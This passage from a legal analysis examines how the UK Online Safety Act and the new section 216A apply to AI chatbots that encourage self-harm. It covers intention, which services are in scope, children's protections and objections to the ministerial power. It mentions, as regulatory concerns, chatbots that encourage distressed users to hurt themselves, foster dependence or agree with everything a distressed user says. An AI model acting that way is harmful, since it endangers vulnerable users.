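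This criticism fits chatbots. A generative model seldom writes the same thing twice, so removing one reply achieves little. A company can do more by changing the model's instructions or testing it before release. Ofcom now accepts that services can assess risk on a "probabilistic basis" without identifying a specific illegal item, but it still tells them to judge each piece of content case by case. In June 2026 Ofcom added that services with evidence of a pattern should use that evidence in these judgements. For a platform that hosts personas, that could mean reviewing hundreds of conversations with the same persona together.

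Ofcom has also shown that it can adopt general inferences about intention. The network complained that the draft was too cautious about cyberflashing, and Ofcom then reversed its position in *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024). Services can now infer the necessary state of mind in most cases.

It would be difficult to do the same for general-purpose chatbots. A general inference of intention is reasonable if most people who do something have that intention, but most companies whose chatbots encourage self-harm do not. The reference to kinds of content does not remove the mental element either, because section 192(4) applies the rules on mental elements and bots to judgements about kinds of illegal content as well as single items. "Kinds of content" may also mean only legal categories, such as terrorism content. The network's approach would improve how companies assess and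 design chatbots, but it would not establish the intention that the offence requires.

Many services will avoid having to judge whether content is illegal by banning more than the law requires. A service whose terms prohibit all encouragement of self-harm can remove it without asking what anyone intended, and Ofcom expects many services to work this way. *The Bypass Strategy* (2024), a research article on the Act, argues that the Act and Ofcom's guidance give platforms an incentive to do this, because they cannot feasibly judge criminal intent and possible defences at their scale. The article's concern about the future of online speech applies less strongly to a chatbot's own replies, since deleting them silences no human author. However, a clumsy filter could still cut off a distressed user who was getting some help from the conversation.

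### Content harmful to children

Children have a separate protection that does not depend on intention. Services that children are likely to use must protect them from content that, in Ofcom's summary, "encourages, promotes or provides instructions for an act of deliberate self-injury", even if the content falls short of the offence. The self-injury does not have to be serious, and content that merely glorifies self-harm may well count as promoting it.

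The rules about mental elements, defences and bots do not apply when a service decides whether content is harmful to children, because section 192(4) confines them to illegal content and fraudulent advertisements. The service judges the material itself, using the relevant information reasonably available to it. Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* has a section on self-harm content to help with this. Taylor Wessing observes that the question is about the content's effect on children, not who or what created it.

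If the distressed user in the third test case were 15, the chatbot's replies would meet the description of content harmful to children, regardless of the company's intention. If an adult received the same replies, the absence of intention would be decisive. Even for the child, however, the duty on a user-to-user service covers only user-generated content, and replies from a company's own chatbot in a private conversation with one user may not qualify.

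## Which chatbots Ofcom can regulate, and the power to add more

Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can regulate a chatbot only if it is, or is part of, a user-to-user service, a search service or a service that publishes pornography. The Act has no separate category for chatbots. Ofcom could therefore have power over only one of two chatbots that run on the same model and are equally likely to encourage self-harm.

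Ofcom explained how it reads these definitions in its open letter of 8 November 2024 and more briefly in an explainer of 18 December 2025. Neither document is binding, and a court could read the Act differently.

### Sorting chatbots by what they do

A service on which users can share a chatbot's output with each other is a user-to-user service, whether the chatbot is the whole product or a small feature of a social network. One of the examples in Ofcom's letter is a group chat in which several people talk to the same chatbot.

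A platform is also a user-to-user service if its users can create chatbots and make them available to others, for example through a library of characters. The platform in the second test case, where a user publishes a persona designed to urge self-harm, is therefore a regulated service.

A chatbot that can search more than one website or database is a search service. Ofcom's example is a tool that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums.

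Services whose chatbots can generate pornographic images, video or audio must use highly effective age checks to keep children out. This duty comes from a separate part of the Act that does not cover self-harm. If a companion app produces explicit pictures but has no search or sharing functions, it must check its users' ages, but the Act does not require it to prevent its chatbot from encouraging them to hurt themselves.

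According to the explainer, Ofcom cannot regulate a chatbot if people interact only with it and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds, and it cannot generate pornographic content. The chatbot in the third test case, which drifts into encouraging a distressed user in private, could easily fit this description.

The distinction has already affected one case. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, notes that in early February 2026 Ofcom decided not to investigate xAI, which provides the standalone Grok chatbot, but continued to investigate the social network X.

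### A company's own bot on a regulated platform

Even on a regulated service, the duties may not cover everything a chatbot writes. Under section 59(14), content on a user-to-user service is illegal content only if it is user-generated, meaning that one user generated, uploaded or shared it and another user can encounter it. Under section 55(4), a user can generate, upload or share content through software or an automated tool that they apply.

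The replies of a user-made persona meet this definition because the user who created it applied the tool and the person talking to it is another user. In a private conversation with a company's own chatbot, the only user is the person talking to it, and nobody else sees the replies. The company is not a user of its own service, and under section 55(4), a bot does not count as a user if the provider controls it.

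A platform could therefore offer two personas with identical instructions, one made by a user and one by its own staff, and only the user's would produce user-generated content. Taylor Wessing likewise concludes that accounts a provider controls, such as Meta's own accounts on Instagram, do not produce user-generated content, whether software or people run them. The firm accepts that a company may have to consider such a tool in its risk assessment, but questions whether the tool produces any content that the company must act on.

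The position is less clear for replies in public threads. If a user calls up the platform's own bot in a discussion that others can read, the user has arguably applied an automated tool, so the reply may be user-generated even though the company controls the bot. Taylor Wessing's argument is stronger for a bot that posts without a user prompting it. Once a user reposts a bot's reply, it is clearly user-generated, because Ofcom treats AI-generated material that users share exactly like human-written material.

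A chatbot service that lets people publish their conversations for other users to read becomes a user-to-user service, but conversations that stay private are still not user-generated content.

### Chatbots that sometimes search the web

Many general-purpose chatbots can search the web but often answer from the model alone. Ofcom has not said clearly how the Act applies to them. Its letter covers tools that "enable" a search of more than one website, which seems to include a chatbot whose user never turns search on. Its explainer excludes chatbots that do not search "when giving responses", which could mean that coverage depends on whether the chatbot actually searches. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) contrasts services that search the live internet with services that draw only on their model, but does not discuss services that do both.

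The Act's wording supports the broader reading. It defines a search service as one that "is, or includes" a search engine, so having a search function should be enough to qualify.

But a search service's duties concern search content, which is broadly what people encounter in or through search results. Suppose a distressed user talks to a chatbot that can search the web but doesn't during the conversation. The company probably runs a search service, but encouragement that the model wrote itself is hard to describe as a search result. Ofcom could argue that every prompt is a search request, since the Act allows people to search by any means, but that is a strained description of someone telling a chatbot how they feel.

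In July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) said in *Growing up in the online world*, its response to a consultation on children's lives online, that the Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most. The Act may cover those services, but if a chatbot is covered only because it can search the web, many of its private replies may still fall outside the duties.

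### What a covered service must do

Besides assessing and reducing risk and taking reports from users, a user-to-user service must remove illegal content that it becomes aware of, and a search service must minimise the risk that users encounter it. Ofcom recommends measures in its codes of practice, such as making a named person accountable for compliance and training moderators properly. A company that adopts all the relevant measures counts as compliant. A company can use other methods instead, but it must record them and explain how they meet its duties. The maximum penalty is 10% of global revenue (Stephenson Harwood, *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*).

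The duties became stricter when the self-harm offence became a priority offence. According to Ofcom, regulations added it to the list in Schedule 7 of the Act in December 2025, together with cyberflashing. Services now have to take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering content that amounts to the self-harm offence. They must also consider whether people could use the service to commit the offence or make it easier to commit.

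In June 2026, Ofcom combined the self-harm offence with the offence of encouraging or assisting suicide in its guidance, so that providers assess both risks but give them one overall rating. Because this was a significant change, every provider must revise its risk assessment, and Ofcom recommended doing so as soon as practical.

Samaritans and the Online Safety Act Network pointed out a drawback of combining suicide and self-harm into one kind of harm. Some of Ofcom's measures, including targets for moderation teams and compliance training, apply only to services that are large or at risk of several kinds of harm. A small service whose only serious risks are suicide and self-harm now counts as having one kind of risk, so those measures don't apply to it. Ofcom replied that there are few such services and that it can still take enforcement action against them. A small platform for companion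 personas could well be such a service.

For chatbots, the update did more to improve the evidence than to change what companies do. Ofcom added chatbot research to its Register of Risks, its main collection of evidence on how harm happens online. This research covers harmful output about self-harm and distressing replies to people looking for informal mental health support. But generative AI is still missing from the shorter Risk Profiles, which companies must take into account. Ofcom is also extending five existing measures from suicide to self-harm. Two of them, tools for blocking other users and for disabling comments, concern contact between people. A third is testing the systems that recommend content. The other two are for search services, and involve letting users report harmful search suggestions and showing crisis information to people who search for material about self-harm. Crisis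 information would probably be the most useful of the five on a chatbot.

Those extensions require changes to the codes, which have to go through Parliament. Ofcom published its drafts in June. On 16 November the online safety minister announced in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) that he was laying amendments to four codes and a new code on proactive technology before Parliament. He described the package as dealing with child sexual abuse, grooming, terrorism "and other serious illegal harms", so it is unclear whether it includes the June changes on self-harm. Parliament normally has 40 days to reject a draft code, so even if those changes are included, they were probably not in force in early December. Companies' duties under the Act apply in the meantime.

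### How the government came to accept that there was a gap

Ministers had assured peers that the Act covered chatbots. Ofcom's 2024 letter was more conditional, listing the circumstances in which the Act applied without saying when it did not. In its explainer a year later, Ofcom said that some chatbots were unregulated and that any change to its powers was a matter for the government and Parliament.

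On 16 February 2026, the UK government publicly changed its position, promising to "shut a legal loophole" and make all AI chatbot providers comply with the illegal content duties. Two weeks later, ministers sent Lord Davies of Gower details of an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, Hanson and Levitt (2026) wrote that work with Ofcom had shown the Act to have "an uneven application to generative AI services". The unregulated services were those that answer only from their underlying model and have no functions for sharing content.

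The amendment became section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which inserts section 216A into the *Online Safety Act*. Section 248 came into force when the 2026 Act received Royal Assent. It gives the Secretary of State the power to regulate chatbots by making regulations, but does not regulate any chatbot by itself.

### What section 216A allows

The power applies to any "AI service", which means an internet service that can generate AI content, or has a part that can, no matter how little of the service's content is AI-generated. This includes standalone chatbots, image generators and, on a literal reading, an online shop with an AI help assistant.

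Regulations can give providers of these services the same illegal-content duties as user-to-user or search services, or similar ones. These duties include assessing and reducing risks, handling complaints and keeping records. Ofcom could receive powers to demand information, issue codes and impose fines. The regulations can exempt some kinds of service, set different rules for others, and apply to companies abroad whose services have links with the UK. They can also require action on every kind of illegal AI-generated content, even where the existing duty covers only priority offences.

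Ministers can use the power only to reduce the risks to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences. The reference to facilitating offences would help in the first test case, in which a man has a chatbot write encouragement to send to his former partner. Because he intends her to harm herself, his use of the chatbot facilitates an offence, and regulations could require the company to reduce the risk of such use. This is possible only because the self-harm offence is now a priority offence.

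The third test case is harder because the self-harm offence requires intention. Section 216A's definition of illegal AI-generated content does not require the content to be user-generated, so a private reply from a company's own chatbot can qualify. But the reply must still amount to an offence. If regulations simply extended the existing duties to standalone chatbots, a company could say it had assessed the risk of illegal self-harm content and found none, because nobody there intended its chatbot to encourage anyone to self-harm.

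The government could deal with this through regulations. Section 216A(14) allows regulations to amend any provision of the Act that mentions bots, including section 59(12), under which bot-generated content can amount to an offence. That would also cover section 192(7), the rule about the assumed controller's state of mind. Regulations could, for example, require a company to judge its chatbot's replies as if a person had written them and meant what they said.

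A company might challenge such a rule in court, arguing that the power exists to reduce the risks from *illegal* AI-generated content and that ministers cannot use it to make lawful output illegal. The government would answer that Parliament expressly allowed changes to section 59(12), and would be unlikely to have done so if regulations could not affect when a bot's output counts as illegal. The government's argument seems stronger to me, although courts tend to read powers to amend Acts of Parliament narrowly.

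### Objections to the power

The most obvious objection to the power is its breadth. CMS, another law firm, said the amendment gives the minister "broad powers" to change the Act through secondary legislation. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, as does the government's memorandum. Regulations under section 216A can amend any provision of the *Online Safety Act* except section 234, which defines "harm".

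In reply, the UK government argued that chatbots work differently from search engines and social networks and need tailored duties, which it could not write until it had consulted and gathered evidence. It also pointed to the two purposes that limit the power and to the similarity between the new duties and the existing ones. Both Houses of Parliament must approve draft regulations before they become law. This is a real but limited check, because the Houses can normally only accept or reject a draft, not amend it.

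Critics also object to the delay. The government argued that regulations would be faster than waiting for another bill, and in July DSIT promised to act "swiftly" to close the loophole, but the Act sets no deadline. Once regulations are made, Ofcom would need time to prepare guidance and codes. If the self-harm offence needs new code measures, Ofcom expects to consult on them in late 2027 and bring them into force in late 2028. Eight in ten UK children use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, and people in both groups turn to them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).

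Another objection is that the power does not cover chatbots whose design is harmful but lawful. A chatbot that encourages a lonely user to depend on it, or agrees with everything a distressed user says, may do a lot of damage without producing anything illegal. The duties listed in section 216A also leave out the duties to protect children from harmful content, so the government would not give a 15-year-old using a standalone chatbot that protection merely by extending the illegal content duties.

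The government plans to deal with some of this separately for children. DSIT intends to require chatbots to give under-18s regular breaks and to restrict sexual role-play. It also promised action on harmful mental health advice and did not rule out banning children from certain chatbots. These plans would not give adults equivalent protection. Regulation also does not guarantee results. At a hearing on 3 November, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the committee's chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties took effect.

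Section 249 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires the government to report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 on its progress towards regulations under section 216A, unless it lays a draft of them first. The government appears to have published neither by early December. DSIT's June progress statement, in *Growing up in the online world* (2026), does not meet this requirement. DSIT published it under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, and the regulations it promised by the end of the year concern age limits on social media.
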